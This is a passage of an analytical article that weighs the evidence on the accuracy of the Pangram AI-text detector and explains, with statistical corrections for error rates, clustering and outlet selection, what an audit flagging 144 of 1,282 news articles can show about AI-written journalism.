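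In languages other than English, the main problem seems to be missed AI text. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 29% of the AI texts in a non-English benchmark. Desai and colleagues' clean false positive result applies only to English. They left out all non-English texts because they suspected that machine translation had played a part in some of them.

### Text that AI has edited

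Pangram is much more likely to flag a person's draft after AI has edited it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. It flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 64% after AI had lightly refined them. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 15% before refinement, perhaps because the writers had already used AI, and 80% after. GPTZero flagged 38% of the older refined abstracts and 49% of the newer ones.

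Whether these flags are errors depends on what a flag is supposed to mean. The researchers count them as a risk of false positives because a person wrote the original and came up with the ideas. A reader who wants to know whether any of the wording came from a chatbot might call them correct.

Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on edited texts because the datasets they used define AI writing differently than Pangram does. The datasets count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Because a detector can't be right under both definitions, an accuracy figure for edited text means little until someone chooses one.

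### Attempts to fool the detector

Pangram's results on humanized text vary widely between tests. Pangram caught more than 96% of the news articles that Jabarian and Imas put through StealthGPT. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, the company claims that Pangram 4 catches 98.83% of AI text from 13 common humanizers. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts after they were humanized. The text types and rewriting methods differ, and abstracts are short, so both sets of results could be accurate, but neither is a safe estimate of the general rate.

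In 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tried to make Pangram fail. Its reporter built a set of 588 AI texts to exploit a weakness he had found in preliminary tests, and Pangram labeled 86% of them human. He was still "relatively impressed" by how well the detector resisted attack. He was more concerned that people treat its result as final, when it should be one part of an investigation.

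The 86% reflects what someone determined to get past Pangram can achieve, so it isn't the miss rate for ordinary articles. A reporter who pastes her notes into a chatbot before a deadline probably isn't trying to evade detection, though someone who sells fake articles to news sites has more reason to try.

### The dispute over WIRED's article

In September 2026, WIRED published "Pangram Has Emerged as the Gold Standard of AI Detection. Should You Trust It?" Ruberry links to it when he notes that people credit Pangram with helping to sink a lucrative book deal. Pangram's defenders replied that the WIRED article gave no concrete evidence of errors.

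The reply is a strong answer to the charge that Pangram often flags human writing. Anyone can easily test that charge on articles from before 2022, and people who have done so found that Pangram flagged almost none of them. Max Spero, the company's other founder, told Columbia Journalism Review that people distrust Pangram partly because there have been "a dozen AI detectors that sucked". That seems plausible, given how poorly the RoBERTa detector did in Chicago.

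Concrete complaints about Pangram mostly concern short extracts or texts that mix human and AI writing. In the summer of 2026, deBoer spliced human and machine prose together in dozens of trials for *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. Every result was 100% human or 100% AI, even though Pangram's own examples show percentages in between. He also reported that the detector labeled a section of about 300 words as AI, then labeled the whole essay as human, so at least one of those results must be wrong. Some of this may be out of date, since Pangram 4 is supposed to handle mixed text better.

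A low error rate also doesn't settle what to do about one flagged text. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) discusses this problem after an accusation that a prize-winning short story was AI-generated. A test on thousands of old documents measures how often the detector errs on similar documents, but it can't show whether the detector erred on this story. Masrour and colleagues concede in Pangram's documentation that errors happen and can harm the people accused. So even if WIRED's critics are right that nobody has documented many false positives, an editor would be wrong to fire a reporter over a score.

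### What the tests imply for news

Most of the tests use texts that are entirely human or entirely machine-written. Real newspaper articles are less clear-cut, and the best sign of this is a comparison by Russell and colleagues, who ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero agreed with 490 of the human labels but classified 108 (21.6%) of the articles labelled AI as human. In the Chicago study, it had missed at most 1.7% of plain AI news. Nobody knows who wrote these 108 articles, so either detector could be wrong about any of them. Given Pangram's record on old text, I suspect most were AI-written and GPTZero missed them, perhaps because people had reworked the AI's prose.

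Pangram is more likely to wrongly flag formulaic articles than its error rate for news suggests. Emi concedes that news is more formulaic than essays or reviews, but says Pangram handles it well because it was trained on so much of it. He still advises against using the detector on template-based writing and long lists of data, and Masrour and colleagues similarly warn about "templated or automated writing". Earnings summaries, sports results and weather reports can closely resemble such writing. Some outlets have for years used software that inserts figures into a fixed template, and the resulting articles are written by neither a human author in the usual sense nor a language model.

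Quotations can also distort an article's score. Suppose a reporter writes a 500-word article that includes a 260-word company statement, and the company's publicist had a chatbot draft the statement. Pangram could correctly attribute 52% of the text to AI, which would put the article over RuntimeWire's threshold even though the reporter wrote all of her own part. Genuine interview remarks can have the opposite effect, lowering the AI share of an article that a chatbot otherwise wrote. Pangram seems unlikely to mistake spoken language for AI writing, since version 3.3 flagged none of 1,058 speeches in Pangram's test.

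Pangram's error rate on translations depends largely on the translation tool. Masrour and colleagues found that it falsely flagged one of 600 pieces of academic writing translated with Google Translate, about eight times the rate for academic writing in English. Chatbot translations seem riskier. When GPT translated five peer reviews from Chinese, Pangram rated all five as AI-edited to some degree.

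Light editing probably matters most for a count like RuntimeWire's. Even at the Chicago rate, Pangram would wrongly flag only about one of 1,282 articles that people wrote without AI. But the abstracts experiment suggests that it could flag well over half of the stories that reporters write themselves and then ask a chatbot to tighten. With another version or a stricter cut-off, it might flag hardly any of them.

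## What can be concluded from 144 flags in 1,282 articles?

Pangram's known errors are too rare to explain more than a small part of the 144 flags, so the audit is good evidence that its sample contained a fair amount of AI-written text. It is much weaker evidence about news in general, because the result depends heavily on which outlets RuntimeWire sampled, and the freely available text doesn't name them.

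### If the articles were a random sample

Suppose RuntimeWire drew its 1,282 articles at random from all the news published in some period. A second random sample would contain different articles, and Pangram might flag 131 or 160 of them instead of 144. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation. If many auditors each drew a random sample and calculated an interval from it, about 95% of the intervals would contain the share that Pangram would flag among all the articles published in that period.

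For 144 flags in 1,282 articles, the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval, gives about 9.6% to 13.1%. This range covers the flag rates, among all the articles the sample was drawn from, that could plausibly have produced 144 flags. If Pangram would flag 9.6% of those articles, samples of this size would contain 123 flags on average, and 144 would be about as high as the count usually gets by chance. If it would flag 13.1%, the average would be 168, and 144 would be about as low as the count usually gets.

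The width depends mostly on the number of articles. A simpler formula gives nearly the same answer, with *p* for the flagged share and *n* for the number of articles:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.1123 × 0.8877 / 1,282) = 0.0088

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.7 percentage points, on either side of 11.2%. Halving that margin would take four times as many articles.

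### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for false positives. Even if people had written all 1,282 articles without AI, a false positive rate of 1% would produce only about 13 flags, and the Chicago rate of 0.08% would produce only about one.

Pangram also misses some AI-written articles, which pushes the count the other way. Medical tests have the same two faults, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction for them in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the fact that the flagged group mixes correct flags with mistaken ones:

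flagged share = true positive rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Prevalence is the true share of AI-written articles, and the true positive rate is the share of those articles that the detector catches. Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If Pangram detects 90% of AI-written articles and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, the corrected share of AI-written articles is (0.1123 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 11.5%. That is slightly more than the uncorrected 11.2%. The sample would contain about 147 AI-written articles, of which Pangram would flag 133 and miss 14. It would also wrongly flag 11 of the other 1,135, for a total of 144 flags.

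False positives and missed AI articles nearly cancel because the sample would have about eight human-written articles for every AI-written one. A rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate therefore changes the total about as much as a rise of eight points in the share of AI articles missed.

The table applies the formula to other error rates.

| False positive rate | AI-written articles caught | Corrected prevalence | Wrong flags among the 144 |
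|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 99% | 11.3% | 1 |
| 0.08% | 90% | 12.4% | 1 |
| 1% | 99% | 10.4% | 11 |
| 1% | 90% | 11.5% | 11 |
| 4.5% | 90% | 7.9% | 53 |
| 0.08% | 34% | 32.9% | 1 |

The first four rows stay within about a point of 11.2%. The last row shows the result if Pangram missed two-thirds of the AI text, as it did with one new model's scientific abstracts in spring 2026. This is an extreme case because a real sample would contain text from many models.

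The 4.5% comes from a test of a different detector. Visokay and colleagues set a smaller, openly available Pangram model to flag 1% of human-written English text in a benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of English-language web pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged almost nothing on pages from the same period, so 4.5% is probably much too high for the audit. But the rise from 1% to 4.5% shows why an error rate measured on one collection of texts may not hold for another.

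Edwards and colleagues call this requirement transportability, and their example shows how much a corrected estimate can depend on it. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arises because the study that measured the test's false positive rate included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected figure would have been about 5.7%.

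Pangram's false positive rate has been measured on far more texts than that. Russell and colleagues, for instance, found that it flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, or 0.10%, even when they counted "mixed" labels as flags. However, people wrote all of those pieces without a chatbot. RuntimeWire's cut-off was half the text, so an article that is 40% AI-written but that Pangram scores at 55% is also a false positive in the audit. Tests on purely human writing cannot measure how often that happens.

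### Articles from the same outlet resemble each other

The interval of 9.6% to 13.1% is calculated as if the 1,282 articles were independent. But articles from one outlet share editors, rules and software, so if Pangram flags one, it is more likely to flag another. Some may be the same article, because newspaper chains often run one story on several of their sites. If a chatbot wrote that story, the auditor could count one use of AI five or six times.

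Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram model's false positives also clustered within particular websites, possibly because the model was reacting to the sites' templates.

Survey statisticians call such groups clusters. *m* is the number of items in each cluster and *r* is the correlation within a cluster. An *r* of 0 means that two articles from one outlet are no more alike than two from different outlets, and an *r* of 1 means that an outlet's articles are either all flagged or all unflagged. The *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* gives the usual formula for the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the value of a sample:

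design effect = 1 + *r* × (*m* − 1)

RuntimeWire's free text gives neither number, so the following inputs are invented. Suppose that the articles came from 20 outlets, with about 64 from each, and that *r* was 0.1. That *r* would fit a group in which Pangram flags almost no articles at some outlets and more than 20% at others. The design effect would be 1 + 0.1 × 63, or 7.3, so the 1,282 articles would be equivalent to about 176 independent ones. The interval would widen to roughly 6.6% to 15.9% with the simple formula, or 7.4% to 16.8% with the Wilson method.

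With 200 outlets and six or seven articles from each, the same correlation would give a range of about 9.1% to 13.4%. An auditor who can score only 1,282 articles should therefore take a few from many outlets. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that measuring more than one member of a cluster has no advantage if all its members are identical. If each of 20 outlets used AI for all of its articles or none of them, the whole audit would provide only as much evidence as one article from each outlet.

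A correlation of 0.1 is high compared with the 0.005 to 0.036 expected in the German survey for people examined in the same place. But articles from one newsroom are probably more alike than neighbours are in health. The newspaper study by Russell and colleagues found AI use in more than 15% of articles at two ownership groups, Boone News Media and CherryRoad Media, and in under 1% at two others, Hearst and Nash Holdings.

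The same study shows that the unit of counting can matter a lot. When the researchers counted articles, they found AI use in 1.7% of those from newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% of those from smaller ones. If the articles were independent and there were no real difference, the probability of a gap this large would be less than 1 in 10²⁵⁰. When they averaged over newspapers instead, the gap shrank to 5.0% against 8.5%, and the probability of seeing it by chance rose to about 3%.

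### The choice of outlets matters most

An auditor can account for clustering in the calculation, but a poor choice of outlets is harder to fix and can change the result more than anything discussed so far.

In another invented example, Pangram flags 2% of articles in national newspapers and 20% of articles on small websites. Three auditors each score 1,282 articles, but they choose different mixtures of the two kinds of outlet.

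| National articles | Small-site articles | Flags | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 282 | 76 | 6.0% |
| 627 | 655 | 144 | 11.2% |
| 282 | 1,000 | 206 | 16.0% |

The outlets' behaviour and Pangram's performance are the same in every row, yet the first and third results are well outside the interval of 9.6% to 13.1% around the second. If the auditors published these totals in successive months, readers might reasonably think AI writing was spreading fast.

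An auditor who knows what share of all news each group publishes can correct this by weighting each group's rate by its share. But RuntimeWire's public total of 144 flags doesn't show the rate for each group.

A larger sample would not help. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared official records with two 2021 surveys that estimated how many adults in India had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey had a median of 25,000 respondents a week, who were not a random sample, and it overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average. The other, a designed survey of about 2,700 people, was off by 14 points. The larger survey was less accurate, even though its narrower confidence intervals made it look more precise. The paper calls this pattern the "Big Data Paradox".

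The newspaper study also has some of this problem, despite its 186,000 articles. Russell and colleagues collected them mainly through RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of a site's new articles. They could not include print-only newspapers or most sites without active feeds, and they caution that their data may lean towards the practices of smaller outlets.

### Three claims that use the same number

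The figure of 11.2% could appear in three quite different sentences.

1. Pangram flagged 11.2% of the articles in this sample. This is a count, so it has no margin of error. To check it, someone needs the same articles, the same version of Pangram and the same cut-off.

2. AI wrote 11.2% of the articles in this sample. This needs a definition of "AI wrote" that covers articles a person drafted and a chatbot revised. It also needs error rates for similar articles at the same cut-off. The confidence interval is irrelevant here, because RuntimeWire scored every article in the sample and the only uncertainty is about the scores. If Pangram's errors were close to the published rates, a figure near 11% is plausible.

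3. AI writes 11.2% of news. This needs everything that the second claim needs, plus a definition of news, a reasonably complete list of the outlets that publish it, and a random selection from that list or weights that correct the mixture. The margin of error also has to allow for clustering.

The third claim is ambiguous even with perfect data, because "11.2% of news" could mean articles published or articles read. A website that publishes 300 machine-written articles a day for almost nobody would raise the share of articles published a good deal but barely change the share read. Visokay and colleagues faced the same problem when studying the web as a whole. The best-connected sites in their study held 4.2% of the pages but 30.2% of the exposure, which they estimated from links between sites.

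Supporting the third claim would take sampling like theirs. They drew about 20,000 sites from each of 71 snapshots of the web, spread across six tiers based on how heavily the sites were linked to. They then drew pages at random within each site, recorded every page's chance of selection, and weighted the results to match the web as a whole. An auditor could do the same for news but would first have to compile a list of outlets.

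### Why one flag is not enough to accuse a writer

Even if the second claim were exactly right, it would not show which of the 144 flags were correct. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, the detector would flag 95 of those and 495 human ones, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. If AI wrote half the essays, 95% of the flags from the same detector, with the same error rates, would be correct.

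Assume again that, at the invented newspapers and websites, Pangram wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles and catches 90% of AI-written ones. About 8% of the flags across the whole sample of 1,282 articles would be wrong. But at the national newspapers, where Pangram flags only 2% of articles, about half of the flags would be wrong, compared with 4% at the small websites. A national editor who relied on the overall figure would badly overestimate the evidence against her reporter.

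With a false positive rate of 0.08% or less, far fewer flags would be wrong, and a flag would be serious evidence. But the rate is an average over many writers, and it could be much higher for some of them. Suppose that one reporter in 1,000 has a style that Pangram wrongly flags 80% of the time, and that it never wrongly flags anyone else. If they all write equally often, the average false positive rate is 0.08%, as in Chicago. That reporter's editor might scan ten more of her articles and take the new flags as confirmation, when they would repeat the same mistake. Scanning articles that she wrote before 2022 would be a better check, since flags on those would suggest that her style, rather than AI use, was the cause.

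A second detector helps most if it works differently from the first. Visokay and colleagues ran the open Pangram model and Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable text is, on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Agreement between such detectors is therefore stronger evidence than two flags from the same detector.

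No number of detectors can show what the reporter did, though. Schnell ranks three claims from weakest to strongest: that a text resembles AI writing, that AI produced it, and that a particular person used AI or broke a rule. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. Even if the reporter did use AI, the newsroom might permit it. Russell and colleagues say near the start of their paper that they draw no conclusions about individual journalists' conduct.

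A dispute over a literary prize shows how quickly people can skip these steps. In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for his short story "The Blue Fighter". Within days, *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged the entire story as AI-generated, except for an excerpt from another author's poem (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*). Kundizeza denied using AI, and the prize's organisers put the story under review. Vauhini Vara, who wrote the *Atlantic* article, cited Pangram's internal research showing that its assessments were rarely wrong, according to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026). Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, said the magazine should have had "evidence of real human investigation" alongside the Pangram result.

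NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (5 December 2026) describes Kundizeza as cleared of the allegations. One case is weak evidence about Pangram's overall error rate.

An editor with a flagged article can ask the reporter for notes, interview recordings and earlier drafts, and ask why he chose a particular source or left something out. Schnell recommends much the same for student essays, because a person can answer a follow-up question. These checks can fail too, since a nervous reporter may explain himself badly and a dishonest one may have prepared his answers. But they bear directly on how the reporter produced the article.

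## How does 11.2% compare with other counts of AI writing in the news?

RuntimeWire's 11.2% is somewhat higher than the best-documented figure for American newspapers, about 9%, and far below a widely reported estimate that AI writes half of all new articles on the web. Most of the difference seems to come from which sites are included and how much AI text an article needs before it counts.

### The University of Maryland study

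The 9% comes from the newspaper study by Russell and colleagues. They started with 6,175 American newspaper websites and dropped those they could not reach or that had no active feed of new articles, which left 1,528. From 15 June to 15 September 2025, a program visited each feed about twice a week and downloaded up to 50 recent articles. Articles from a few papers, including *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, came from a commercial archive instead. The final collection had 186,507 articles, or about 122 per newspaper.

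Newspapers that published hundreds of articles between visits are underrepresented because of the limit of 50. The total therefore describes a broad sample of newspapers better than it describes everything American newspapers published that summer.

Pangram 2.0 labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, a total of 17,059 articles (9.1%). Only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers in the collection (4.2%) had any such article.

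Both of Pangram's founders are among the authors, so it helps to know how much the result depends on their detector. In the 1,000-article comparison, GPTZero agreed with 78.4% of Pangram's AI labels and 98% of its human labels. If those rates held across the whole collection, GPTZero would flag 0.784 × 5.2% + 0.02 × 90.9%, or 5.9% of all articles, plus any mixed articles it flagged, for a total between 5.9% and 9.8%. GPTZero might well have given a lower figure than Pangram, but not a very different one.

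Russell and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in October 2025, and the final version appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual conference. The overall share stayed at about 9%. The final abstract adds a finding about factual errors, and the researchers doubled the number of articles they checked for disclosure of AI use.

The ranking of newspaper owners also seems to have changed. The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, a news item about the preprint, put Boone News Media first, with AI use in 20.9% of its articles, and Advance Publications second, with 13.4%. In the final version, CherryRoad Media is also above 15%, which would move Advance down. Newspapers often change owners, and the final version uses ownership records from November 2025, so the researchers may have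 assigned some papers to different owners.

### Which newspapers and which topics

Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at small newspapers and 1.7% at large ones, but a subset of small papers with very high rates raises the small-paper average. At least one of them had every article flagged. At the median paper with a circulation below 100,000, Pangram flagged 2.9% of articles, compared with 1.8% at the median larger paper. A statistical test that compares the papers' ranks, and so gives less weight to extreme cases, found no significant difference between the two groups.

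The circulation data also has weaknesses. The comparison included only 24 of the larger papers, and circulation figures were available for about half of all the newspapers in the study. These figures count printed copies, so a site with a small print run and a large online audience goes into the "small" group.

The rates by topic range from 27.7% for weather and 16.1% for science and technology to 4.3% for conflict and war, according to Everything-PR's *AI Study* (2026), a public relations trade site's summary of the final version. Weather contributes little to the total because it was the subject of only 0.76% of the articles. Pangram flagged around 390 of the roughly 1,400 weather articles, which is about 2% of all the articles it flagged.

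Weather reports are also formulaic, and Pangram Labs itself advises caution with formulaic text. To see whether the detector reacts to certain topics, Russell and colleagues looked at opinion pieces from 2022, when few writers used chatbots. Pangram flagged only 5 of 4,344, with no significant differences by topic. In 2025 it flagged 267 of 7,932, and the rates differed clearly by topic. This is decent evidence that Pangram doesn't generally flag articles just for being about a topic such as science, but almost no opinion pieces are about the weather, so the check leaves out the most doubtful topic. There is better evidence for one owner, Advance, which tells readers that it uses AI for weather reports. Pangram flagged 81% of its weather articles.

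Language made a larger difference. Pangram flagged 31% of the non-English articles, most of which were in Spanish, and 8% of the English ones. At these rates, non-English articles made up about one in six of those flagged, though they were only 5% of all articles.

To see whether chatbot translation could explain this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles, 100 with each of Pangram's three labels, into 12 languages. Translation lowered the average AI score. Of the 100 articles that Pangram had labelled human in English, it flagged 4 in Spanish and 28 in Japanese. So translation alone can't easily explain a rate of 31% in mostly Spanish articles, at least if newspapers use similar software. The researchers call their results across languages exploratory.

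They also looked at stories that appeared on more than one site. Pangram flagged 3.1% of the exact copies as AI-generated, many of them Associated Press stories that newspapers had reprinted. It flagged 14.3% of the articles that were very similar but not identical. Sites probably had a chatbot rewrite some of those, though an editor who trims an agency report also produces a near copy.

### Ten reporters over time

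A count from one summer can't show when AI use began, so the researchers looked back through the careers of ten reporters. Each had published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and had at least three articles labeled AI or mixed in the 2025 collection. Nine had worked for ten years or more. The researchers ran Pangram on 20,132 articles by the ten reporters.

Pangram flagged essentially none of the articles from before ChatGPT, but 15.7% of those from 2023, 36.1% from 2024 and 40.4% from 2025. The reporters had written for years with essentially no flags, so their natural style is unlikely to be the cause. The change is sometimes visible in the prose. In 2019 one reporter wrote about a plan for California's Salton Sea, naming the water manager who had described it and giving the date of the meeting. A later, flagged article under the same byline called a new state agency "a comprehensive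 initiative to reverse decades of ecological damage".

The 40.4% depends heavily on one reporter, who published 519 of the group's 887 flagged articles in 2025. Without that reporter, the share would be 22.7%. Individual rates ranged from 2.3% to 90.1%. Because the researchers chose these ten reporters for their flagged articles, the series shows how AI use developed among reporters who took it up, not among reporters in general.

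### Factual errors in AI-labelled articles

Russell and colleagues also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They counted the articles with at least one of what they call hallucinations, fluent claims that are false or that the source material does not support. They found 41 among the AI-labelled articles and 5 among the human-labelled ones, which gives the widely quoted ratio of 8.2.

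The *Los Angeles Sentinel*, for example, printed a claim that 52% of adult women in the United States are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure is 19%. An article in Florida's *Suncoast News* quoted officials at a public meeting, but most of the quotations do not match the transcript. *The Advocate-Messenger* reported in a history of itself that it comes out in print five days a week, when it comes out twice a week.

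A difference of 41 to 5 is far too large to be chance, but the ratio is much less certain because it rests on only five articles in the human group. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 20, so "several times as many" would be a safer summary than "8.2 times".

The cause of the difference is harder to determine. Language models invent facts, and invented quotations are an error one would expect from them. But AI-labelled articles come disproportionately from smaller papers, which may have nobody to check statistics, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the article. If the 200 articles reflected that pattern, the newsrooms' lack of checking explains some of the gap. A researcher could isolate the chatbot's effect by comparing AI-labelled and human-labelled articles from the same papers on the same topics.

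The test left out mixed articles, so it provides little evidence about articles that a reporter wrote and a chatbot tidied. The 41% also can't be applied to RuntimeWire's 144 articles, which came from different outlets and passed a different threshold.

### Has the share risen since 2025?

The Maryland team has the data to answer this for newspapers. AI News Audit's June 2026 update added articles published up to 12 June. Pangram 3.3 has now scored both years' articles, so a change of detector can't explain a difference between them.

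However, the update gives no overall share for the newer articles. The only total on the page, under the October launch entry, is the roughly 9% for summer 2025, which is now more than a year old. The changelog therefore doesn't show whether the newspapers' share has risen, though anyone can download the scores and compare the same newspapers a year apart.

Evidence from outside the project is mixed. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) tracked words in a large news archive that GPT-4.1 had used much more often than people did when continuing human texts. Those words became more common, while comparable ordinary words did not. The method doesn't rely on an AI detector, so the result is a useful independent sign that chatbots have affected news writing. But it can't show what share of articles AI wrote, and some of the increase may come from journalists who picked up the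 vocabulary by reading AI prose.

In Turkey, by contrast, *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT rewrote or revised 2.5% of the news in three newspapers, with no significant yearly trend up to January 2026. The researchers built their own detector. The flat 2.5% could mean that the newspapers adopted AI early and used it modestly, but a detector with a 2.5% false positive rate would produce the same result if nobody used AI.

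### "At least half" and "any AI text"

RuntimeWire's figure is about two percentage points above the Maryland one, even though RuntimeWire's threshold of half is stricter. The Maryland researchers counted every article with an AI or mixed label, so their 9.1% could include an otherwise human-written article with one machine-written section.

The Maryland rate would be lower under RuntimeWire's rule. The 5.2% of articles labeled AI-generated would presumably all still count, but only some of the 3.9% labeled mixed would pass the halfway mark. The Maryland rate would then be between 5.2% and 9.1%, and RuntimeWire's rate would be 1.2 to 2.1 times as high.

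Conversely, if RuntimeWire's sample had the same balance of AI-generated and mixed articles as the newspapers, between 11.2% and 19.6% of it would contain some AI text. The balance may be different, though. Pangram has also changed a good deal since version 2.0, and its newer labels for AI-assisted text could change which articles count as mixed or AI-generated.

So the real difference between the two samples is probably larger than the headline figures suggest. This could be because RuntimeWire's articles are more recent, from a period when more writers used chatbots, or because they come from a different kind of site.

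### Half of new articles on the web

The 50% estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite. Graphite counts an article as "primarily AI-generated" if more of its text is AI-written or AI-assisted than human, which is the closest rule here to RuntimeWire's. The researchers took 55,400 English-language articles at random from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and ran Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero on each. GPTZero labels each article instead of giving a proportion, so they counted articles it labeled "mixed" as AI. They averaged the three detectors' results.

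By this measure, AI wrote 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. The share has stayed close to half since early 2025, and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* reported the plateau in May 2026 as a sign that the feared takeover had not happened. Graphite suspects that publishers limited their use of AI because AI articles do badly in search results. Its separate research found that these articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT, so they probably make up much less than half of what people read.

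Graphite counted company blog posts and listicles as articles, along with news. Its sample included only pages with a publication date and code that identifies them as articles to search engines. Sites that want search traffic have the most reason to add that code, and also a strong reason to publish cheaply and often.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used the same archive and got a total of 10%. The researchers ran a free Pangram model on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. They set the threshold at 0.2 out of 1 to match the commercial detector's labels. A low threshold flags more pages, so it can't be the reason Pew's total is a fifth of Graphite's.

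The difference comes mostly from the age and type of the pages. Pew Research Center included shop pages, old forum threads and anything else in the archive, much of it from before chatbots existed. When it restricted the sample to pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share rose to 35%. That sample covers more than three and a half years, including the early months when Graphite also found much less AI text, so the remaining gap is smaller than it looks. The type of site also mattered. In 2026, about one in ten .com pages showed signs of AI writing, compared with only about one in a hundred .edu and .gov pages.

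Visokay and colleagues, who weighted their sample to represent the crawlable web, estimate that about one page in four had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and find that the share is growing faster each year. This may be consistent with Graphite's plateau. If half of all new articles are AI-written every quarter, the AI share of everything online keeps rising as new pages are added. But a constant inflow of AI articles wouldn't normally make that growth accelerate, so other kinds of page may still be changing quickly.

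In Graphite's study, Pangram classified 1.8% of 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT's release as primarily AI. That is over 20 times the false-positive rate that the University of Chicago researchers measured on news. Some of these flags may be real errors on messy web text. Others may be correct, because a site may have rewritten an old article with a chatbot and kept the original date. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1.8% of RuntimeWire's human-written articles and caught 98.6% of the AI ones, as in Graphite's test, the corrected share would be about 9.7% instead of 11.2%. About 21 of the 144 flags would then be wrong, more than the published error rates for news imply.

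### One day of world news in 2024

An older count used a sample closer to news than Graphite's but much broader than the Maryland one. NewsCatcher, which sells access to news articles, supplied Pangram Labs with 857,434 articles from 26,675 publishers worldwide, all published on 1 July 2024. Pangram classified 59,653 of them, or 6.96%, as AI-generated. Very few scores fell in the middle of the range, so a different cut-off would have changed the total little.

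Beauty, technology and business had the highest shares, and politics was below average. Ghana stood out among countries. Pangram Labs found many sponsored articles and cryptocurrency scams among the flagged texts, along with sites that exist only to carry advertisements. It estimated that these sites produce about half of the AI-generated content online, but admitted that they have no firm definition. The company sells advertisers a list of AI sites to avoid, so it had a commercial reason to draw attention to them.

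The 7.0% count covered one day, with an early version of the detector and the chatbots of 2024. The three news counts, in order of date, are 7.0%, 9.1% and 11.2%, but the apparent rise of about two points a year isn't a trend. The first count covers publishers worldwide, including advertising sites, while the second covers American newspapers under a looser threshold. RuntimeWire has not said publicly what the third covers. If all three had measured the same outlets in the same way, the rise might be much steeper, or there might be none.

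### How the choice of sites changes the total

| Count | Date of articles or pages | What the sample covers | What counts as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuntimeWire | Not public | 1,282 news articles | At least half of the text | 11.2% |
| Russell and colleagues | June–September 2025 | 186,507 articles from US newspapers | AI or mixed label | 9.1% |
| NewsCatcher | 1 July 2024 | 857,434 articles from publishers worldwide | AI classification | 7.0% |
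| *From Perceptions To Evidence* | Up to January 2026 | Three Turkish newspapers | Rewritten or revised by AI | 2.5% |
| Graphite | January–March 2026 | English-language articles on the web | More AI or AI-assisted text than human text | 49.9% |
| Pew Research Center | July 2026 archive | 10,000 English-language web pages of any age | Score of 0.2 or more | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | August 2026 archive | Web pages, weighted to match the crawlable web | AI-generated or AI-edited text | About 24% |

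The table mixes several detectors and thresholds, but the shares still vary widely when both stay the same. The Maryland study used one version of Pangram on one summer's articles and found a share of 0.7% in the news pages of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and 20.9% at Boone's newspapers in the preprint.

The result also depends on what counts as a news site. The Maryland researchers started from a directory of newspapers, which excludes most advertising sites, but they still found one "newspaper", the *Argonaut*, that was entirely AI-generated. A general news feed will include many more such sites. Sites that reprint corporate announcements could also raise the total. In *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, Aerts (2026) reports that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI text.

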